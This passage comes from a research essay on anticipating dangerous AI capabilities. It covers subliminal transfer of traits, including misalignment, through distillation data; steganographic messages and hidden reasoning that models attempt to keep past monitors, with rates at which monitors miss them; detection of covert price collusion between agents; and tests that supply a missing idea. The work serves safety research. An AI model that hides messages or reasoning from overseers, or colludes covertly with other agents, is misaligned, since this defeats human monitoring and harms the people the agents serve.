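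A convention can also arise after training, while agents work together. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) find in *Despite Instructions* that some models form one when their only feedback is whether they succeeded, while a closely related model does not. Testing agents before they start working together would not reveal such a convention, because it would not exist yet.

### Traits that pass between related models

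Models may also share something like a convention because they have a common origin. The best evidence comes from work on distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from material unrelated to those traits, which the paper calls subliminal learning.

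In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence and trained a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

A more serious trait also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave in many other ways. They then had it write number sequences and removed 34 numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 666. A student trained on these sequences gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of students with well-behaved teachers. When the teacher instead wrote correct solutions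 to school maths problems, the student gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students with well-behaved teachers.

Numbers written by one model usually had no effect on a student built from a different base model, the general-purpose network that developers adapt into specialised versions. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other and reportedly started from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues also considered a teacher and student that start with identical weights. They proved that if the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal, a student that takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any material, will also move towards that goal, except in a rare special case.

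So a common origin can take the place of an agreed convention. Unlike reading a secret message, though, subliminal learning appears to require training. When Cloud and colleagues showed the number sequences to a model without training it on them, its preferences did not change. These experiments give no reason to think that two copies of a model can read each other's hidden signals in conversation. They suggest a slower danger, in which a bad trait in one model could reach its successors through training data that looks clean.

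The traits were also simple. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge this and say the mechanism is still unclear. *Beyond Owls* (2026) later extended the result to a skill, using a teacher that was good at counting letters and wrote answers to general instructions. In one setup, a student with the same base model gained 32.5 percentage points from training on these answers and reached 59.8% on a letter-counting test. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as before, although it reached 80.9% when researchers trained it directly on the task.

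Other researchers have found that a shared base is helpful but not essential:

- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that loved cats wrote a million number sequences. Another copy of the model trained on them then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same data did so in only a few percent, but it had never done so in 1,000 answers beforehand.
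- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer in every condition tested, including between small models of different sizes, which cannot have started from the same weights.
- In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), students with a different base acquired the trait at least as strongly as students with the same one in all eight comparisons. The explanation offered is that models trained on similar data develop similar internal structure.

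These results are compatible if models can come to share a hidden signal in more than one way. Identical starting weights seem to have a strong effect, and similar training data a usually weaker one that is sometimes just as strong. A developer who checks its model with another company's probably reduces the risk of a shared hidden signal, but cannot assume the risk is zero, especially since companies train their models on much of the same text.

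### When one bit is enough

A very narrow hidden channel may seem harmless, and computer security has long relied on this idea. In 1973 Butler Lampson described a program that processes a customer's confidential data and then sends its owner a bill. The program could hide some of the data in the bill's exact amount. Lampson advised removing such channels where possible and otherwise reducing how much they can carry. The most that can leak is then the channel's capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages.

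Schroeder de Witt accepts this limit on information but denies that it limits harm. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to leak the most damaging part of a record. If the sender and receiver understand the world in the same way, they may both see which question matters most, and then the channel only has to carry the answer. One bit is 0.01% of a 10,000-bit record, but if it reveals whether a person has a particular illness or is likely to default on a loan, leaking it may do most of the harm that publishing the whole record would.

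According to Schroeder de Witt, a cap on leakage would also cap harm if any one of three conditions held: the sender is not strategic, the two parties have no way to agree on a harmful question, or the channel carries less information than the answer to the most harmful question contains. The third condition is hard to meet. If 1% of people have an illness, learning whether a particular person has it yields only 0.08 bits on average, so a one-bit channel would have more than enough capacity to reveal the answer.

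The third condition is easy to meet when the harm requires a lot of data. Stealing a one-terabyte file through a channel that carries one bit per message would take eight trillion messages. Narrow channels are therefore a good defence against theft of a model's weights but a poor one against a signal to act. In the assurance game, one believable message was enough to get both copies to join.

This argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and its weakest step is the assumption that the parties agree on the question. Two agents could easily disagree on which fact about a customer is the most damaging, and a one-bit answer to an unknown question is useless. But the argument does raise a problem for tracking hidden communication. A natural approach is to measure how long a message a model can hide. If one bit is enough for serious harm, the ability could become dangerous when models can hide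 only very short messages, leaving little or no warning.

### Hiding a message and hiding a thought

In the broadest test of models' ability to send hidden messages, *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) gave each of 34 models from six families an everyday question, a sequence of digits and a rule for hiding the digits in its answer. Because Karpov supplied the digits and the rule, the models only had to write a natural answer that followed the rule. They did not have to devise a way to hide the message or agree on one with a partner.

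This skill improved over model generations. Averaged across all lengths, Claude Opus 4 hid 43% of the numbers correctly, Opus 4.1 hid 45% and Opus 4.5 hid 55%. In the smaller Haiku line, the figure rose from 9% for Haiku 3 to 20% for Haiku 4.5. Accuracy fell quickly as the sequences got longer. Opus 4.5 got 79% of the numbers right in sequences of eight digits, 46% in ten and 12% in fifty. When the eight digits were separate one-digit numbers, however, it hid the whole sequence correctly every time.

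Four arbitrary digits hold about 13 bits, so by Schroeder de Witt's argument the best models could already hide far more than a dangerous signal might need. They could also do so without being easily detected. In the trials with three leading models that Karpov examined, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the answers for hidden content and missed more than 88% of the encoded answers in every group.

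The trend was less clear for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 hid 31% of the numbers, more than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. The newer models may have been less willing rather than less able, but a tester who looked only at the scores might conclude that the ability had declined. GPT-5.2 refused the instruction but still hid part of the sequence in 6 of 644 trials. Refusals are reassuring about how a model tends to behave, but they also keep testers from taking the measurements that would give early warning.

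Karpov's second experiment was much harder. Models often solve problems by writing out their reasoning, which people or other models can read for signs of bad intentions. A model that could hide its reasoning in text about something else would escape this check, but it would have to work out each intermediate result and hide it at the same time. It would not need to agree on anything with another agent, because it would be both writer and reader.

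Karpov tested this on five models and four kinds of problem, mainly arithmetic, equations and mazes. The problems were ones that a model could nearly always solve by reasoning openly but usually not by answering at once. An attempt counted as a success only if all of the following were true:

1. The hidden answer was correct.
2. The monitoring model noticed nothing.
3. The model failed the same problem when it answered directly.
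4. The model also failed it after writing 400 full stops, which gave it time to compute but nothing to compute with.

The success rate was at most 11% in all 18 combinations of model and problem, and zero in most. Models were usually caught when they solved the problem, and most attempts that went unnoticed had failed to solve it. Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems after writing full stops that it failed to solve covertly, and it solved none covertly that it failed to solve after writing full stops. So even the correct hidden answers probably did not come from hidden reasoning.

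This is good evidence that models could not do much hidden reasoning when asked to in this way, but weaker evidence about how suddenly they might learn to. Karpov ran about 50 problems per combination, and a model that succeeded 5% of the time would have an 8% chance of failing all of them. All five models were also fairly recent, so the results do not show a trend over time. The task is all-or-nothing because two skills must work together at every step, and one of those skills is already improving.

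Karpov relied on instructions and did no fine-tuning. The experiments also excluded models that could not turn off their separate internal reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7, which refused even the simplest hiding task in an earlier round. A developer could easily close both gaps because it can train its own models and remove their refusals.

### Scoring the sender and the receiver separately

Researchers usually measure hidden communication by whether the receiver recovers the message, which doesn't show whether the sender or the receiver caused a failure. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the two separately. Three models wrote 7,200 texts under six rules for hiding messages, and each model first tried to recover the messages from its own texts. The researchers also wrote a program that was given the correct message and checked whether it could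 be recovered from the text.

In 168 texts, or 2.3% of the total, the model failed to read a hidden message that was present. Anyone who checked only whether the model read the messages would have counted these as failures to hide one. The true share may be higher because the program could find only the kinds of pattern it was written to look for.

The program found the message in 706 texts only after the researchers added patterns that the instructions never mentioned. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 675 of these texts. Under one rule, Gemini could read 331 of its own 400 messages, while the original version of the program had found none in the expected form. A tester who relied on that version would have concluded that Gemini could not follow the rule, when it had applied the rule in its own way. To check for accidental matches, Tailor and colleagues tried the added patterns on 1,500 texts paired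 with unrelated messages and found none.

They also gave identical texts to all three models. On one set of 158 texts, Gemini read 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini read 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 read one. Gemini had written 153 of these texts itself, so the difference may be due partly to skill and partly to models recognising their own habits more easily.

A further test separates these explanations to some extent. Tailor and colleagues took 72 texts by Gemini and told the other models how to extract the hidden symbols:

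| Receiver | Messages read with the original instructions | Messages read after an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 72 | 57 of 72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16 of 72 | 30 of 72 |

Claude could do most of the task once it knew what to look for, so it had mainly lacked the convention. GPT improved less, but it rebuilt all 72 messages when the researchers gave it the correct symbols, so its main difficulty was picking the symbols out of the text. Although both models had low scores, Claude was much closer to success. A few sentences of explanation would take it most of the way, while GPT would need to get better at finding the symbols.

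A test that hides ordinary words may overstate how accurately a model can receive information it could not have predicted, such as a password. Tailor and colleagues changed one character in each of 58 hidden messages that Gemini had read correctly. Gemini still gave the original message in 44 cases and the new one in only four. When they replaced whole messages, it read 48 of 49 correctly. Gemini was clearly reading the hidden text, but it seems to have corrected apparent spelling mistakes.

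### Comparing a partner with an outsider

Once agents have a convention, overseers can look for its effects on the receiver's behaviour. During the Second World War, American censors sometimes reworded telegrams in case the wording carried a code. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The reply suggested a code, because an ordinary relative would hardly have noticed the difference.

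Anwar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure that needs no baseline of innocent text. They compare how much a message helps two readers with a task: a receiver who may know the code, and a trusted outsider of similar ability who does not. Suppose the message raises the receiver's score from 40% to 80% and the outsider's from 40% to 50%. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between these gains, 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points, and the outsider gets only a quarter of the receiver's benefit. The measure works even for messages that are perfectly secure by Cachin's measure, as long as they change what the receiver does.

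Denamganaï's test is closer to the censor's. It replays a recorded situation to the partner twice, once with the original message and once with a reworded one that means the same, and measures how much the partner's choices change. It then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the public history but not the code. If the partner can either keep its price or lower it, and keeps it 90% of the time after the original message but 30% of the time after the reworded one, its score is 0.6. If the outsider's score is 0.02, the gap is 0.58.

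Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market where sellers could message one another. In some markets, two sellers had a secret code for coordinating their prices. The gap was 0.59 when they used only the code and about 0.5 when they also stated an intention openly. It was close to zero in all three conditions without a code, including one in which two sellers colluded openly. A model that read only the messages of the seller who sent the code found nothing suspicious in any of the 50 markets. A model that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody was colluding.

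This is a strong result in a favourable setting. All the agents ran on one model, the researcher had supplied the code, and the colluders did not know about the test. A code based on a message's meaning rather than its wording would survive rewording and leave no gap. For example, if two agents agreed that any mention of shipping costs meant "hold your price", a faithful rewording would still mention shipping costs. The test also cannot detect agents whose coinciding interests lead them to collude without messages.

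Overseers might instead pose as one of the agents and see how the other responds, as the warden hoped to do with forged letters. Schroeder de Witt expects this to stop working once agents can verify who sent a message, as Simmons's prisoners insisted on being able to do. Many companies will want their agents to have this ability anyway, to protect them from fraud, so an ordinary security improvement could stop overseers from using this method.

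Comparing partners with outsiders can reveal a code soon after agents begin to use it, but cannot show that two agents are about to start. Before they share a convention, a partner reads the messages no better than an outsider, so the comparison shows no gap however skilled the agents are. For advance warning, testers have to give agents a convention and measure how well they use it, as Karpov did for senders and Tailor and colleagues did for both senders and receivers. Testers also have to watch for ways agents could acquire a convention, such as training together or receiving repeated feedback on joint work. A developer usually knows when it has arranged either of these, even if it cannot predict which convention will result.

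## Capabilities that hinge on a single idea

Two agents that lack only a shared convention can go from failure to success without becoming more skilled. An agent working alone can do the same if it lacks only an idea.

In August 1949 a wildfire trapped a group of firefighters in Mann Gulch, a canyon in Montana. *Intuition and Insight* (Zander, Öllinger and Volz, 2016) describes how one of them, Wagner Dodge, suddenly thought of burning the vegetation ahead of him so that the main fire would have no fuel when it arrived. He lit a second fire, stepped into the burnt patch and survived. Dodge had never heard of the method, but he already had all the skill and equipment it required. The method, called an escape fire, is now standard practice.

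An *insight-gated capability* is one that a model has the skill to carry out but lacks until it finds one particular idea. With the idea, the model is likely to succeed. Without it, the chance of success is close to zero, and the search for the idea gives no sign of getting closer. The chance of success on one attempt is then

P(success) = P(find the idea) × P(carry it out, given the idea).

Suppose a model thinks of the idea in one attempt in 100,000, and its chance of then carrying it out rises over three generations from 20% to 40% to 80%. Its overall success rate rises from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 125,000, so 100 test attempts would almost certainly produce no successes in any generation. Anyone who measures only complete successes would miss the model's steady growth in skill because it so rarely has the idea.

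### Whether people sense an insight coming

The claim that the search gives no sign of progress is the hardest part of the definition to check. Psychologists have tested it on people with puzzles. In one, a prisoner in a tower has a rope half as long as he needs to reach the ground, so he divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. The solution is that he split the rope lengthwise, but someone who pictures cutting it across can think for a long time without getting any closer to it.

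In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) asked people to mark every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a scale from cold to hot. One experiment compared insight puzzles with puzzles that people solve in several steps, and another compared them with school algebra. The ratings rose gradually during the last minute before people solved an algebra problem, but on insight puzzles they hardly rose until the answer came.

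The difference was moderate. In the algebra experiment, the average correlation between the type of problem and the steepness of the rise was 0.35, where 1 would mean that every algebra problem showed a steeper rise than every insight puzzle. If we compared one solved problem of each type, the algebra problem would show the steeper rise about two times in three.

Students were also poor at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Metcalfe and Wiebe found a correlation of 0.40 between students' predicted rankings and their results in algebra, but only 0.08 for the insight puzzles, which was not significantly different from zero. Students expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%.

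The share of students who solved a puzzle was a much better guide to whether a particular student would solve it, with a correlation of 0.77. (This figure is slightly too high, because each student's own result counted towards the share.) The puzzles therefore had a stable difficulty that outsiders could measure by counting successes, even though the people working on them could not sense it. If AI models are similar, counting how often a model makes a breakthrough will be much more useful than asking it how close it is to one, provided there are some successes to count.

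A feeling of progress may even suggest that someone is about to give a wrong answer. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, people's ratings of their progress rose by at most one point on a ten-point scale in 78% of the cases where they found the right answer. The ratings rose more steadily before wrong answers.

Metcalfe and Wiebe's choice of puzzles probably helped produce their result. They felt free to drop puzzles that people in earlier experiments had described as a matter of grinding out the solution. They also proposed defining insight problems by their flat ratings, which would make it true by definition that insight comes without a feeling of progress.

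### Progress that solvers do not notice

People may make progress on a problem without feeling it. Bowers and colleagues (1990) showed people sets of three words and asked whether a fourth word linked them. In a similar task, "horse" links "power", "shoe" and "radish". Zander and colleagues report that people can recognise that a set has a link even when they cannot name it. Bowers and colleagues concluded that the solution builds up gradually in memory. *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process* describes their theory, in which each clue activates related memories until the person can name the link.

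*Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* (2023) reviews several later experiments that found similar signs. Durso and colleagues (1994) asked people working on a word puzzle to rate how closely pairs of words were related. On average, people rated the pairs that mattered for the solution as more closely related as they got closer to solving the puzzle. Novick and Sherman (2003) showed people anagrams too briefly for them to solve. The longer people saw an anagram, the better they could tell whether it had a solution. Ellis and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they solved anagrams that included one useless letter. People gradually looked at that letter less over several seconds before they answered, even when the answer seemed to come to them suddenly.

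Other results are less consistent. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018) gave 36 people three-word riddles and found that their sense of being close to a solution rose more steeply at the end when the solution came with an "Aha!" experience. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, which used magic tricks, found no significant difference in ratings between tricks people solved with insight and those they solved without it.

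The choice of statistics can also make a jump look gradual. In *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, Bilalić, Graf and colleagues used eye movements to argue that people may gradually change how they see a problem. *Tracing Cognitive Processes*, by the same research group, presents data on a puzzle where people must correct a false matchstick sum by moving one stick. Most people concentrate on the numbers, but the solution requires changing the plus sign. Solvers began to look at the plus sign much more only in about the last tenth of their solving time. A standard analysis, which fits a smooth trend to the whole period, made this shift appear to begin earlier, while a method designed to find sudden changes placed it correctly.

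These experiments are good evidence that a solver can make progress without being aware of it, at least on word puzzles. They are less useful as a model for early warning, because the researchers already had the answer. Durso and colleagues knew which word pairs mattered, and the eye-tracking researchers knew which symbol to watch. Testers looking for a dangerous idea that nobody has found would not know what to measure. Hidden progress in training is usually hard to detect for the same reason.

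The judgements about anagrams and word links are more promising, because the solver makes them without knowing the answer. Testers could ask a model which unsolved problems look solvable, but they could check its judgement only on problems whose answers they knew. The warning might also be very short. Even when signs appear a few seconds before one person finds a solution, a weaker solver might not have shown them months earlier.

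### Searching with a constant chance

In the simplest model of a search without progress, every attempt has the same chance *q* of finding the idea. If *q* is 1 in 100,000, a red team that makes 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of finding it. If users or copies of the AI make a million attempts after release, they have a 99.995% chance.

In such a search, failed attempts don't make the next one more likely to succeed. A model that needs 100,000 attempts on average at the start still needs another 100,000 on average after failing 50,000 times. An insight-gated capability therefore differs from a long task with milestones, where testers can see how far a failed attempt got.

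Even if *q* rises steadily across generations, deployment will usually reveal the idea before testing does. If *q* quadruples each generation, a million attempts in deployment would reach a 95% chance of finding the idea about five generations before 1,000 attempts in testing would. Where a method like PassUntil is practical, testers can narrow this gap by sampling more. With 100,000 attempts, they would have a 63% chance of finding an idea with a *q* of 1 in 100,000.

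The assumption of a constant chance may be too pessimistic. Copies of a model reason in similar ways, so a million attempts may repeat the same few approaches. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the model can reach the idea at all, and that if it can, it does so once in 10,000 attempts. A red team's 1,000 attempts would still have about a 1% chance of success, but a million attempts after release would have only a 10% chance. If the chance were constant, the same result in testing would mean that a million attempts would almost certainly succeed. However, users bring their own knowledge and materials, which may lead the model to approaches that testers never prompted.

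### Passing the idea on

Once one copy of a model has found an idea, people or other copies can give it to all the rest. In the example above, the model can carry out the idea 80% of the time, so being given the idea would raise its success rate from 1 in 125,000 to 80%. A 100-trial test would produce no successes the day before the discovery and about 80 the day after, if testers included the idea in the prompt. The model's weights would be the same on both days, so testing each new model before release would not catch the change.

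A discovery spreads only if someone saves it, so an idea that one copy of a model finds in a private conversation may never reach other copies. If each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success (*q*), a million attempts would produce ten discoveries on average. If each discovery had a 5% chance of reaching other copies, the chance that at least one did would be about 39%. A discovery would be much more likely to spread among agents with a shared message board, like the one OpenAI's agents set up in 2026.

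The recipient must also recognise that the idea is good. Dodge's colleagues at Mann Gulch did not trust his plan enough to use it. Ideas for attacking computer systems may also stop working once they spread, because defenders can learn of them and fix the weakness.

In mathematics, a new idea can spread within days. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2026 an AI solved an open problem using a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within a few days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

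### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems are a useful test of whether models find new ideas, because there is no known solution for them to remember. But reports of AI successes rarely mention how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* measures success rates under fixed conditions on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

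Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all its attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Distinct arguments |
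|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 3 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1 |

Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 of the other conjectures, all failed. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

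On problems 74 and 126, the change between models was abrupt. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, each for less than $300, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. A developer who had only Sol's results on these problems would have had no reason to expect its successor to solve both every time.

### One idea or long work

The abruptness does not show that either problem depended on a single idea. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three different arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also used three. If several arguments solve a problem, no single idea is necessary. More likely, Astra was better in general at finding and completing proofs of this type.

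The costs for problem 126 also fit poorly with a pure search that has the same chance of finishing at every moment, which would produce some very quick successes and some very slow ones. The most expensive of the four proofs cost only 1.6 times as much as the cheapest, and four successes from such a search would be this close together only about 1% of the time. However, Astra also had to write each proof in Lean, and if that added a large fixed cost, the totals could be similar even if the time needed to find the idea varied a lot.

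Problem 548 is a better candidate. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any network with enough connections must contain every branching pattern, or tree, of a certain size. Mathematicians had proved many special cases but not the full statement. Astra's short proof counts certain connections across every possible ordering of the network's points, and shows that a network missing one of the trees could not have so many connections. Little work remains once someone has thought of counting this way. With one success in three attempts, the true rate at which Astra finds the method could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

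Problem 1, which Erdős first raised in 1931, may also depend on a particular idea. The problem is how tightly one can pack a set of whole numbers if no two groups of them may have the same sum. Astra's two disproofs were essentially the same, but two are too few to show that no other approach would work. Problem 571 seems to have depended more on sustained work than on a particular idea. The successful attempt took 41 hours, and Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five.

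The benchmark cannot settle the question, because a model scores only if it both finds the right argument and writes it in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove from first principles a result that the original paper could cite. A model that discovered the same argument during a $300 attempt might well have scored zero.

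Some earlier models may also have been closer than anyone realised. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that Sol and Fable had since proved one of the same results in ordinary chats. thezvi argues that the barrier is often just asking a model the right question. If so, the missing idea was partly the choice of problem, which people supplied. The later proofs are weaker evidence than a controlled test, since a model that can find the published proof doesn't have to discover it.

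By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI published many of the solutions in a release of more than 700 proofs. At least 12 of the conjectures that Astra had not solved in Epoch AI's attempts were therefore solved within about two months, so a few failed attempts at each had been poor evidence that they were out of reach. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the chance that each of its attempts would succeed without knowing how many it made.

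### When the idea is not enough

The definition also requires that success be likely once the model has the idea, but often it isn't. According to Metcalfe and Wiebe, Weisberg and Alba found that people given the key to an insight problem did not necessarily solve it. In the matchstick experiment, 34% of people solved the puzzle within five minutes. The researchers then told the rest that they could change the operators too, and only another 11% of the participants found the answer.

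The nuclear chain reaction is the best-known historical example. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an atomic nucleus struck by one neutron released two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would grow by itself. Nuclear weapons also depended on later discoveries, though this looks like the single idea behind them. Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way, and he searched for one without success. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Physicists confirmed within months that this splitting released extra neutrons, but they did not achieve a self-sustaining reaction until December 1942.

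The nuclear chain reaction was not a capability that hinged on a single idea. For five years after Szilard thought of it, the chance of achieving it was practically zero. Even after 1938, it took a large organisation years of work, which produced many intermediate results that an informed observer could have followed.

Szilard lacked, among other things, the idea that neutrons could split a uranium nucleus. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and probably split it, but thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken apart, but few physicists took the suggestion seriously.

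A capability that requires two ideas is much easier to reach if people or models can find them separately. Suppose each idea independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in any attempt. If both must occur in the same attempt, a million attempts have about a 0.01% chance of success. If someone can recognise and save each idea on its own, as Szilard did with the nuclear chain reaction, a million attempts will almost surely find both.

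Other people's discoveries can also change the chance of carrying out an idea. Physicists given Szilard's idea in 1937 could not have built anything with it, and a test result showing this would have been out of date by 1939.

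## Testing by supplying the missing idea

A developer cannot predict when a model will find an idea that nobody has had, but it can learn what the model would do with one. In a *supplied-idea test*, testers give the model the missing idea and check whether it can do the rest of the task. If it can, a single discovery by anyone would be enough to create the capability, and the developer can prepare for that.

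### Building a ladder of help

The test has five steps:

1. Testers choose a task that the model cannot do. If the real task is too dangerous, they use a harmless stand-in that needs similar skills, such as breaking a toy cipher instead of one that protects real data.
2. They read the failed attempts to find where the model gets stuck.
3. They write a *ladder of help* with four rungs: no help, a general direction, the key idea and a full plan.
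4. They run the model many times on each rung, with the same tools and time limit.
5. They compare the success rates to see which rung makes the difference.

For the puzzle about the prisoner with half the rope he needs, the direction might be to think about other ways of dividing a rope. The key idea is that a rope can be split along its length. The full plan would be to separate the strands, tie them end to end and climb down.

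Researchers who use hints to train models have written rules for writing hints that testers could borrow. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a template for three levels of hint, from a pointer to the key concept to substantial guidance. None of them may reveal the final answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) limits hints to one to three sentences and forbids them to name the right option or state the final number.

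The pattern of results suggests what is holding the model back. These are invented examples:

| No help | Direction | Key idea | Full plan | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 60% | 70% | Knowing where to look |
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 70% | The idea |
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 65% | Turning the idea into a plan |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | Carrying out the plan |

All four models would look the same in an ordinary test. But the model in the top row could gain the capability at any time from a lucky prompt, while the one in the bottom row would first need to become much more skilled.

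### What the failures then imply

Suppose a model fails all 200 attempts at a task without help. A model with a true success rate of 1.5% would do that only about 5% of the time, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5%. When testers supply the missing idea, the same model succeeds 60% of the time, which suggests that finding the idea is the main obstacle. Since unaided success requires both finding the idea and carrying it out, the model's chance of finding it in any one attempt is below 1.5% ÷ 60%, or about 2.5%.

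The 200 failures alone could not have shown this. If the model could carry out the idea only 2% of the time, it might have found the idea in up to three quarters of its attempts and then failed to carry it out.

The 60% is also an estimate. If it comes from 60 successes in 100 runs, a bound that allows for error in both measurements is about 3.7%. A model may also generate an idea and not pursue it, but it will probably pursue one that appears in its instructions. The bound therefore applies to the probability that the model both generates the idea and pursues it.

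A 2.5% limit on the chance of finding the idea still allows about 150 successes in 10,000 attempts. To show that the chance was below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 500,000 unaided attempts, all of them failures. The success rate with the idea is more useful, and testers can track it from one generation of models to the next. A model that carries out the idea only 10% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 aided runs, so the test can give warning long before unaided runs do.

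### Guided runs in Cybench

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind with *Cybench*, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. In each task, the contestant has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They ran eight models on each task without guidance, then again with the task divided into questions, such as which file contains the flaw. The last question always asked for the hidden text, so they could compare the two results directly.

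Guidance made little difference to the number of tasks solved. GPT-4o's total rose from five to seven, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from seven to six. Across all eight models, successes rose from 31 in 320 attempts to 35. Guidance had a clearer effect on the difficulty of the tasks solved. Without it, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, while GPT-4o with guidance solved one that had taken 52 minutes. In another experiment, with three attempts per task and a different interface, guidance raised Claude's total from 8 to 11, including a task that had taken people just over two hours.

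Even these gains may not all come from the guidance. Unguided agents had 15 turns per task, while guided agents had five turns per question, so guided agents had more turns on any task with more than three questions.

The hardest task took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. The guidance pointed to the right type of attack, but no model succeeded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models struggled to reach the "insights" that take experts a long time, and this task needed several. But the guidance supplied only part of what was missing, so the result doesn't show whether the models lacked the other insights or the skill to use them. A complete series of hints would have included one that supplied all of the insights.

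Researchers still use Cybench, though not always in this way. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran 39 of the challenges three times each and scored only the final answer, so its scores don't show why an agent failed.

### Twenty forgotten algorithms

The closest published match to a supplied-idea test uses ideas that are already in every large model's training data. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) chose 20 standard algorithms, such as methods for finding the shortest route through a network. They used *unlearning*, further training that suppresses particular knowledge, to make three small models forget one algorithm at a time. They then gave each model a programming problem with a time limit designed to require an efficient method.

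Each model made 128 attempts with no hint, 128 with a high-level hint and 128 with a step-by-step explanation. After a failed submission, it received feedback and could try again. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Problem (algorithm) | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the majority item in a list (Moore's vote) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
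| Undoing a reordering of text used in compression (inverse Burrows–Wheeler) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Searching a text for a phrase (KMP) | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Tracing a route that uses every link once (Hierholzer) | 0% | 0% | 5% |

After 128 unaided failures on each problem, testers can be 95% confident that the model's unaided success rate is below about 2.3%. For the majority problem, the model could nearly always carry out the method once it was explained, so its chance of finding the method was also below about 2.3%. For the route problem, it succeeded only 5% of the time even with the explanation, so it might have found the method in almost half of its unaided attempts. Although the unaided results were identical, the model only needed to find the method to solve the majority problem, and was much further from solving the route problem.

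The explanations were close to full plans, however, and no level of help supplied the key idea alone. A jump from 0% to 100% between the high-level hint and the explanation therefore does not show that one idea made the difference. Bellman–Ford, a method for finding shortest routes, is a better example. A sister model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, never found it without help but succeeded 84% of the time with the high-level hint and 88% with the full explanation, so the short hint contained almost everything the model lacked.

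Feedback on failed attempts helped models use ideas more than it helped them find new ones. When the researchers removed the feedback, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average unaided success rate fell from 30% to 21%. When a stronger model wrote the feedback, the rate rose to 37%. In all three cases, the model solved 10 of the 20 problems at least once.

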